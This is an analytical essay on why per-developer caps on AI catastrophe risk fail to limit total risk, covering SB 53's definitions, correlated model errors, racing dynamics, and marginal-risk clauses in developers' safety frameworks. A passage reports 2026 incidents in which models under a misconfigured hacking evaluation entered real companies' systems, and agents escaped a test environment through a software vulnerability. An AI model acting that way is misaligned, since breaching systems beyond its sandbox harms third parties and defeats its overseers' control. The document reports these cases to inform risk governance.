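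Consolidation also leaves each subsidiary with limited liability. A group can move losses into one company, let it go bankrupt, and leave customers and other creditors to bear the shortfall. Weber therefore argues that consolidated accounts should come with joint liability for the whole group. An AI developer could similarly place a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. A probability cap on the whole group would cover the model's risk but would not ensure that anyone could pay for the harm.

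Weber proves what a sophisticated insurer could do under these rules, but he does not show that any insurer has done it. He leaves for future research how to write the necessary transfers as contracts on assets that managers cannot easily manipulate.

### What AI law treats as one unit

A cap on catastrophe probability would have to specify what counts as one developer, one model and one catastrophe. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines all of these for other purposes. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so there is no such cap for a developer to evade by splitting up. But legislators could easily reuse its definitions in a later cap, and any gaps in them would carry over.

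SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage to a "single incident". According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

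Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", total harm can be large even if each incident falls below it. Ten unrelated attacks that each kill 40 people would kill 400, but none would meet the threshold on deaths alone. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would have little reason to combine unrelated attacks.

The definition is stricter when several developers contribute to the same attack. Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, a developer's activity counts if it will "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose attackers use models from three companies and kill 60 people. On a natural reading, each company that made a material contribution is responsible for a risk of 60 deaths, rather than a share of 20 that falls below the threshold. This reading stops developers from dividing the severity of an incident, but it does not add up the probabilities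 that they create separately.

Some duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. Amendments raised the revenue threshold for this group from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. If the threshold applied to each company separately, a developer could stay below it by spreading its revenue over several subsidiaries. SB 53 prevents this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, including companies under common control through intermediaries. A cap that used the same rule would treat the five entities in the earlier example as one developer with a 5 per cent risk.

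The amended bill also leaves out models below a threshold of training compute. Like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, it applies to each model separately, so ten models just below it are all left out, whatever risk they pose together. However, a developer that spreads its compute over ten models will usually get ten weaker models, whereas a company that uses Galichon's lottery to pass its losses to subsidiaries keeps exactly the same business.

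Some duties apply to each model and others to the company. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must also publish an annual framework for managing catastrophic risks. A cap tied to the transparency report would apply to each release, while one tied to the annual framework would apply to the whole developer.

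Regulators could not quickly redraw these units if developers began to organise themselves around them. An amendment removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to the committee analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the California Department of Technology can recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature would have to adopt them.

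### Risk that is already divided

Galichon's company deliberately divides one risk to satisfy a rule. The risk of an AI catastrophe is already spread over several independent developers, even if none of them is trying to evade a rule. Each can estimate its own risk honestly and stay within its cap, and the total can still exceed what society would tolerate.

The remedies for deliberate division are therefore much less effective when the risk is divided among rival AI developers. Rules on affiliates and consolidated accounts apply to companies under common control, which rivals are not. Weber points out that even in finance, common control may not be necessary. He cites work by Paul Embrechts, Haiyan Liu and Ruodu Wang on a measure related to VaR, in which separate firms trading in a market arrive at the same division of risk that a central manager would choose. The result does not apply directly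 to AI developers, because they do not trade catastrophe risk with one another, but competition has already divided the risk among them without any trading.

When a financial group creates another subsidiary, the group's total risk stays at q and each piece becomes smaller. A new AI developer instead adds its own allowance of ε to the total risk that the caps permit, and the existing developers' shares do not shrink.

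## What per-developer caps allow in total

Ten developers that each keep within a 1 per cent cap may together pose a risk of 1 per cent, nearly 10 per cent, or well above 10 per cent, depending on how their failures combine. Only the first developer to reach some decisive capability may matter, or a single failure may be enough for a catastrophe, or systems from several developers may together do harm that none would do alone.

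### When one failure is enough

An engineered pandemic is a catastrophe whichever company's model helped to start it. Suppose n developers have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of causing a catastrophe this year. Then:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower limit holds because whenever the riskiest developer fails, at least one developer has failed. The upper limit is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Adding the developers' probabilities counts an outcome with one failure once and an outcome with three failures three times, so the sum is at least as large as the total. The total equals the lower limit if the other developers fail only when the riskiest one does, and equals the upper limit if no two fail in the same year.

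If failures are independent, the chance that all n developers avoid a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances. With the same probability p for each:

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For developers exactly at a 1 per cent cap, this gives:

| Number of developers | All fail together | Failures are independent | No two fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
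| 3 | 1% | 2.97% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.90% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.56% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |

If failures are independent, the total risk here is close to the sum of the individual risks because two developers rarely fail in the same year. Ten developers form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 0.01 per cent chance of both failing in the same year, which takes about 0.45 percentage points off the sum of 10 per cent. The overlap grows with the size of the risks. Five independent risks of 30 per cent give a total of 83 per cent, while their sum is 150 per cent, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

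Each of the ten developers has a VaR of zero at the 99 per cent level, but if their losses are independent, the VaR of the whole group is zero only at levels up to 90.4 per cent. Weber's formula gives 90 per cent for insurers that deliberately divide a loss among ten companies, so ten developers acting honestly can weaken the standard almost as much as one group trying to evade it.

The table applies to anything with its own cap. If the cap is on each model and five developers each release four models a year, the total for the year is in the row for twenty. Adding an eleventh developer raises the total from 9.56 to 10.47 per cent if the risks are independent, even though the cap is unchanged and every developer meets it.

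### Failures with a shared cause

Developers that train on similar data, copy one another's methods or buy from the same suppliers are unlikely to fail independently, because one flaw or event, called a common cause, can make several of them fail together.

Suppose that each of ten developers has a 1 per cent risk, and that 0.8 points of it come from a single flaw that would make all ten fail. The other 0.2 points come from each developer's own separate mistakes. The union bound then counts the shared flaw once and the separate mistakes ten times:

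P(at least one catastrophe) ≈ 0.8% + 10 × 0.2% = 2.8%

If the separate mistakes are independent of one another and of the shared flaw, the exact total is 2.78 per cent. The total is roughly c + n(p − c), where c is the shared part of the risk, p is each developer's overall risk and n is the number of developers. In this example, each further developer adds about 0.2 percentage points rather than a full point.

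Here are the ten developers again, with a 1 per cent risk each, under different amounts of sharing:

| | At least one fails | Two or more fail | All ten fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two fail together | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Independent | 9.56% | 0.43% | about 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1 |
| 0.8 points shared | 2.78% | 0.82% | 0.80% | 0.1 |
| Wholly shared | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

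The last column is constant because ten risks of 1 per cent average a tenth of a failure a year, whether or not the developers share risk. Sharing means the same average number of failures occurs in fewer years. A year with any failure has 1.05 failures on average if the developers are independent, and 3.6 if 0.8 percentage points of each developer's risk are shared.

Whether society should prefer shared causes depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If a single failure would end civilisation, further failures add no harm, and sharing the flaw cuts the chance of that happening from 9.56 to 2.78 per cent. If each failure does the same amount of damage, expected damage is the same in every row. But if damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one, expected damage rises from 0.11 units when the developers are independent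 to 0.82 when they share the flaw.

Bank regulators face this trade-off. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many kinds of asset. But if every bank does so, they all hold much the same assets, and a loss large enough to ruin one will ruin many at once. An economy can absorb an isolated bank failure but struggles when many banks fail together. Regulators have to choose between letting each bank diversify fully and requiring banks to hold different assets, which makes each bank somewhat more likely to fail.

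If AI developers all adopt the best known safeguard, each lowers its own risk, but they all share any flaw in the safeguard. This trade-off is good if one failure is already the worst case, but less so if society would rely on the remaining developers' systems to contain the damage, since those systems would have the same flaw. A per-developer cap favours the common safeguard in both cases because it does not account for joint failures.

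Insurers call the build-up of losses from one cause accumulation risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could reach thousands of businesses at once. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI risks. In their example of disproportionate costs, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew their cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider.

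### How similar the models' errors are

A regulator with ten separate estimates of 1 per cent cannot tell which row of the table applies. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the available evidence on how much the developers' risks overlap concerns ordinary mistakes.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random guesses.

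In the set of 71 models, sharing a company went with about 2 points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with more than 5 points. The link between accuracy and agreement held even for models with different makers and designs. Caps are aimed at frontier developers, whose models are the most accurate, so the overlap may be largest among those developers.

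Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants are a poor match for the job and any competent ranking would put them low.

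Their main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the total risk depends on how often both are wrong on the same occasion. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, comes closer to measuring that. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from rival companies that have since been replaced by newer ones, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the figure almost unchanged at 0.78.

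In the example with 0.8 points shared, the correlation between any two developers' failures is about 0.80. Spiro's result does not confirm this figure, because his measure makes forecasters look alike even when they share no flaw. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to everything have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome enters both errors in the same way. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models have something extra in common, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

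Multiple-choice tests have a different weakness, which is that models may agree because they favor the same answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one very small model. A slight excess of such grouping remained when he counted only questions a model got right in every rotation as correct, and he traced it to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicate questions. Letter preference could explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured, though probably less of it among the most accurate models, which guess less often.

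Together, the studies make independence a poor assumption, but they do not give a value for c. A regulator that wanted to be safe without knowing c would have to use the sum.

### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 one mistake by a supplier led to failures at four of the largest developers. The supplier, an Israeli security company called Irregular, tests how well models can hack by placing them in a simulated network and setting them a challenge, such as stealing hidden information. A configuration error gave one of its test scenarios an internet connection it was not supposed to have.

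Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, the earliest in January, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. CBS News reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* that the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

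Google disclosed its own incidents in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* recounts how Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini guessed a password to that company's service. In the other two, web searches led it to public pages that exposed other companies' login details. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

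OpenAI also disclosed a breach during an Irregular test. Its better-known incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, should be counted separately. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, those agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own test environments through a previously unknown software vulnerability.

Suppose ten developers had each estimated a 1 per cent chance of such a breach in a year. A regulator that treated the estimates as independent would have put the chance of four or more developers having one at about 2 in a million. If the developers share a contractor, the chance is roughly that of the contractor making one bad mistake. The harm was limited, and we can't infer from this how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that fierce competitors depended on the same supplier for a safety-critical task.

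After the shared mistake, each model could still act differently. Google says Gemini stopped in all three instances, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* contrasts this with the incidents at other developers. A common cause of this kind raises every developer's probability of failure at once without making failure certain, so the overlap is smaller than in the worked example.

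A shared tester can also introduce the same error into every developer's estimate. Suppose a flaw in the tests makes each model look five times safer than it is. Ten developers each report a 1 per cent risk and pass the cap, but each poses a 5 per cent risk. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent. Comparing the ten reports would not reveal the error, because they all agree.

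### When only the first developer matters

Some scenarios for very advanced AI have a single winner. The first developer to build a decisively powerful system can prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, so the outcome depends on whether that first system is safe. Let wᵢ be the probability that developer i gets there first, and qᵢ the probability of catastrophe if it does:

P(catastrophe) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ ≤ largest qᵢ

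The probabilities of being first add up to 1, or to less if it's possible that nobody gets there. The total risk is therefore at most a weighted average of the qᵢ, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If three developers have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of being first, and their systems would carry risks of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 per cent, the total is 0.69 per cent. A 1 per cent cap on every qᵢ keeps the total at or below 1 per cent, however many developers there are.

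This works only if the regulator caps qᵢ, the risk of catastrophe if the developer wins. A developer that estimates its overall chance of causing a catastrophe will report wᵢqᵢ, which is smaller. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to win and each would build a system with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Each can truthfully report a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and pass, but the total risk is 10 per cent. This total equals the union bound because only one developer can win, so no two of these catastrophes can both happen. Under this measure, a developer's reported risk can fall simply because it has more rivals.

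In an online exchange, one critic objected to judging each developer by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, and argued that N developers raise the total risk N times as fast as one. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, it rises by 10 per cent. The critic also put the number of frontier developers at between three and ten, so on a simple calculation each developer's share is still a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

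One reply offered a counterexample. Three reckless developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of making that system safe. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome:

three developers: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28 per cent

two developers: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4 per cent

A single developer would pose a 72 per cent risk, so the first developer accounts for most of the total risk. The third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

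The critic accepted the point but replied that simple multiplication is more accurate when the risks are small. For example, if each developer had a 1 per cent chance of building such a system, with the same 10 per cent chance of making it safe, the total risk would be 1.79 per cent for two developers and 2.67 per cent for three. The third developer would add 0.88 points, almost exactly a third of the total. Any useful cap would keep risks in this low range, where the total is close to the sum of the developers' individual risks. The critic also conceded that shared technology makes these risks overlap, which reduces what each developer adds, but noted that extra competitors might push everyone to take more risk.

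### How competition changes the risks themselves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

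A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Consider first the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams have chosen the same s, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount δ (delta) changes its prospects in two ways:

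1. Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains δse/μ.
2. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and would now do so with a less safe system. This costs it δ/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula would give 1 or more, and the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten.

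Armstrong and colleagues also solve versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. At the maximum enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

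When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and risk falls in every version. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and adding teams is likely to put the runner-up closer behind, which leaves the leader less room for care. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

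The model has a single winner, so capping every team's risk at 1 per cent would keep the total at or below 1 per cent, however many teams there were. But the number of teams affects whether they would comply. With ten teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, and with μ and e equal to 1, each team would prefer a 90 per cent risk to the permitted 1 per cent. Each therefore has a strong motive to evade the cap or understate its risk.

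The model is deliberately simple. Teams choose their safety level once, know exactly how much risk it implies, and trade it against speed at a fixed rate, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The incentive to give up safety for speed is more general. Where one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a new competitor would add its own risk and, through this incentive, might also raise everyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces their number, and building trust between them, which reduces enmity.

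### Harm from several systems together

Two systems can each be fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination. For example, one company's model might find flaws in software but refuse to write attack code, while another's writes such code for anyone who already has a flaw to exploit. An attacker with access to both could use the first to find a flaw and the second to write the code that exploits it. Tests of each model alone would miss this danger, and so would a risk estimate based on those tests.

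For such harm, even the sum of the developers' estimates is not an upper limit. Let ten developers each have a standalone risk of 1 per cent, and let each of the 45 pairs of developers have a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that needs both their systems:

sum of the ten standalone estimates = 10%

total if all these events are independent = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁵ ≈ 27.8%

Every developer stays within a 1 per cent cap, yet the total risk is almost three times the sum of the caps. The union bound still holds, but it has to include every event that could cause a catastrophe, and the standalone estimates leave out 45 of those events.

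A regulator could restore the limit by counting each joint catastrophe against both developers involved. The "materially contribute" test in California's SB 53 suggests this approach. By the union bound, each developer's figure would then be as high as 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent cap would force developers to act. But to calculate that figure, a developer would need to know how its system behaves alongside those of nine rivals, including unreleased versions.

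Methods for estimating such risks are at an early stage. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on connected tools and other systems downstream. Trout and colleagues ask insurers' risk modelers to develop catastrophe scenarios that include failures emerging from many interacting agents, and want bodies such as the Council of Lloyd's, which oversees the London insurance market, to track exposure across the whole market. Insurers have a commercial reason to do this, because they must pay all the claims when many of their policies are triggered at once, but AI developers have no equivalent reason to add up their competitors' risks.

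The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of developers. An eleventh developer forms ten new pairs, so at 0.5 per cent a pair it could raise the total by as much as 6 percentage points, even though its standalone estimate is still 1 per cent.

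## Caps on added risk when the baseline is what competitors have released

A cap can also apply to the risk that a new model adds, rather than to the whole risk that its developer poses. Suppose each release may raise the annual probability of catastrophe by at most δ, compared with a baseline that includes every model already available. Each new model then joins the baseline, and the next release may add another δ. If R₀ is the probability at the start and Rₖ the probability after k releases:

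Rₖ ≤ R₀ + kδ

If each release may add at most δ = 0.1 percentage points of risk, and five developers each release four models a year, the twenty releases can together add 2 points without breaking the cap. The next year's baseline includes those 2 points, so twenty more releases can add another 2.

A cap on the risk each release adds does not limit the total, because the number of releases keeps growing, whereas an annual cap on each developer at least limits the sum of their separate risks. The 2-point figure is still an upper bound, since many releases will add less than δ and developers withdraw some old models.

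Developers can also divide a large increase into small ones. A model that adds 0.5 points breaks the cap if it is released in one step but passes if its developer reaches it through five versions that each add 0.1 points.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*) separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and they warn that with post-AI baselines each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has called a similar problem "risk creep" (reported in Williams,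 Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI brief).

How much a pre-AI baseline helps depends on how the models' risks combine. Suppose each model may add at most 0.1 points of risk over the baseline, and attackers always use the most dangerous model available, so that only its risk matters. Under a post-AI baseline, the first model may carry a risk of 0.1 points, the next 0.2, and the twentieth 2. Under a pre-AI baseline, no model may carry more than 0.1 points, so the total can't exceed 0.1 either. But if each model brings a separate danger, such as its own chance of escaping human control, twenty models can add about 2 points under either baseline.

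| What the cap limits at each release | Total if only the most dangerous model matters | Total if every model adds a separate risk |
|---|---|---|
| The rise above the risk from all earlier models | 2 points | 2 points |
| The new model's own risk, compared with a world without AI | 0.1 points | about 2 points |
| The risk of all models together, compared with a world without AI | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

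Only the rule in the bottom row prevents accumulation in both cases. Under that rule, how much risk one developer may add depends on how much of the allowance the others have already used, which no public body tracks.

Alaga and Chen make more modest recommendations. They want developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind a risk, and to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

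### What the developers' policies say

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. One principle in European transport regulation does require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but they find it hard to imagine an aviation company being allowed to lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

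Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

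Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. According to the company, earlier versions promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

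The current policy regulates how Anthropic may use the argument. If the company judges that AI systems impose a high risk industry-wide, and relies partly on its own small contribution to justify going ahead, its published risk report must:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment
- set out any benefits of continuing
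- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't set a figure for δ or limit how often Anthropic may use the argument.

An appendix sets out two commitments that depend on where Anthropic's competitors stand. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed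 their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, where the argument from marginal risk is most tempting, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

These commitments may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Clear evidence of a lead will be hard to obtain, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

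The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

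OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would keep it from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far OpenAI could relax its own.

The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its models. Its *Path to Astra* describes the first of them to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

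Both companies also use fixed baselines. One of OpenAI's tests for biological and chemical danger measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a baseline such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under these policies, a fixed baseline can determine whether a model counts as dangerous, and a moving baseline influences how much protection the model gets.

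In the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected, the other four frameworks are less explicit. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other models. Meta treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, that definition would mean that neither of two equally dangerous models is critical once both are available, because the scenario could occur with either one alone.

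### When a copy adds almost nothing

Suppose anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen. If a second company then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, a terrorist who was going to use the first gains almost nothing. Let r be the risk from the most dangerous model available and s the risk that the new model would pose alone. If attackers always choose the most dangerous one:

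added risk = s − r if s is above r, and zero otherwise

In a market full of imitators, k releases may therefore add far less than kδ. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity specialists sometimes reason similarly that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. They accept that a company could reasonably ask why it should pay for precautions that don't make the world noticeably safer. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because researchers can often compare two models without knowing the absolute probability of disaster for either.

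The same formula can assign a risk to no developer. Suppose two developers each offer an unprotected model, the same attackers could use either, and the risk is 1 per cent. Withdrawing one model leaves the risk at 1 per cent, so each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, and the reported contributions total zero. Yet withdrawing both models removes the whole risk. The earlier critic's objection to marginal risk concerned risks that add up across developers, but this example shows that the formula can fail even when they do not.

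Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer. Some courts would hold every operator liable anyway, and the brief suggests that AI developers could face similar claims.

### The conditions behind the argument

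A duplicate of an existing unprotected model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the existing model and can easily switch to it. Suppose only a fifth of would-be attackers know of such a model and have the skill to run it, and that they create a 0.5 per cent annual risk. A famous company then removes the safeguards from an equally capable chatbot that every would-be attacker can use. If risk rises in proportion to the number of attackers, it reaches 2.5 per cent. Removing the safeguards therefore adds 2 percentage points, twenty times the δ in the opening example, even though the capability was already public.

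Attackers may also gain from using two models together, because models with similar overall capabilities can have different strengths. A perfect copy would offer no such gain, but Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

Accidents depend less on what else is available. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice or worsens a user's delusions, the number of people harmed grows with the number of users, even if another company's model is also bad. Most of these harms are too small to count individually as catastrophes, but loss of control can follow the same pattern. In the brief's example, one risky model carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double that chance, or raise it by less if the two share a flaw.

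Suppose five developers each keep their risk of losing control to 0.2 per cent, and a sixth releases a model with a 1 per cent risk. The five then relax their safeguards until each has a risk of 0.9 per cent. All five are still more protective than the sixth, but if failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the six loses control rises from about 2 to 5.4 per cent. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase ought to prevent this, since each developer adds about 0.7 percentage points. But the five could reach the same level of risk through 35 separate decisions that each add 0.1 points, and each decision might look too small to matter. Neither OpenAI's "meaningfully" nor the "small" in Anthropic's earlier policy is defined numerically.

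Even under a precise limit, a company would have to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk almost unchanged. Developers struggle to assess capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and outside testing may not reveal them all. Companies have occasionally evaluated one another's models, which could help, but competitive pressure gives each an incentive to underrate the others' precautions.

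Honest errors also accumulate, because a cap lets through the models whose risk the developer has underestimated. Suppose every new model truly adds 0.2 points, and estimates are equally likely to come out at 0.1 or 0.3, so they are right on average. With a cap of 0.1, developers release only the half that they underestimated, and each of those adds twice the permitted amount. Twenty releases therefore add 4 points instead of the 2 that the cap implies.

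Standards could fall suddenly, if one careless release prompts several companies to lower their safeguards together, or slowly, through many small exceptions. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires it to lower its safeguards when a rival does, and companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

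## What per-year caps allow over time

Like a cap on each release, a yearly cap does not limit the total, because the number of years keeps growing too.

Let hₜ be the hazard in year t from all developers together, meaning the probability of a catastrophe in that year if none has happened before. People reach the end of year T without a catastrophe only by getting through every year up to then, so:

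P(catastrophe by year T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

The formula has the same form as the one for independent developers, but it doesn't require the years to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on no catastrophe having occurred in earlier years.

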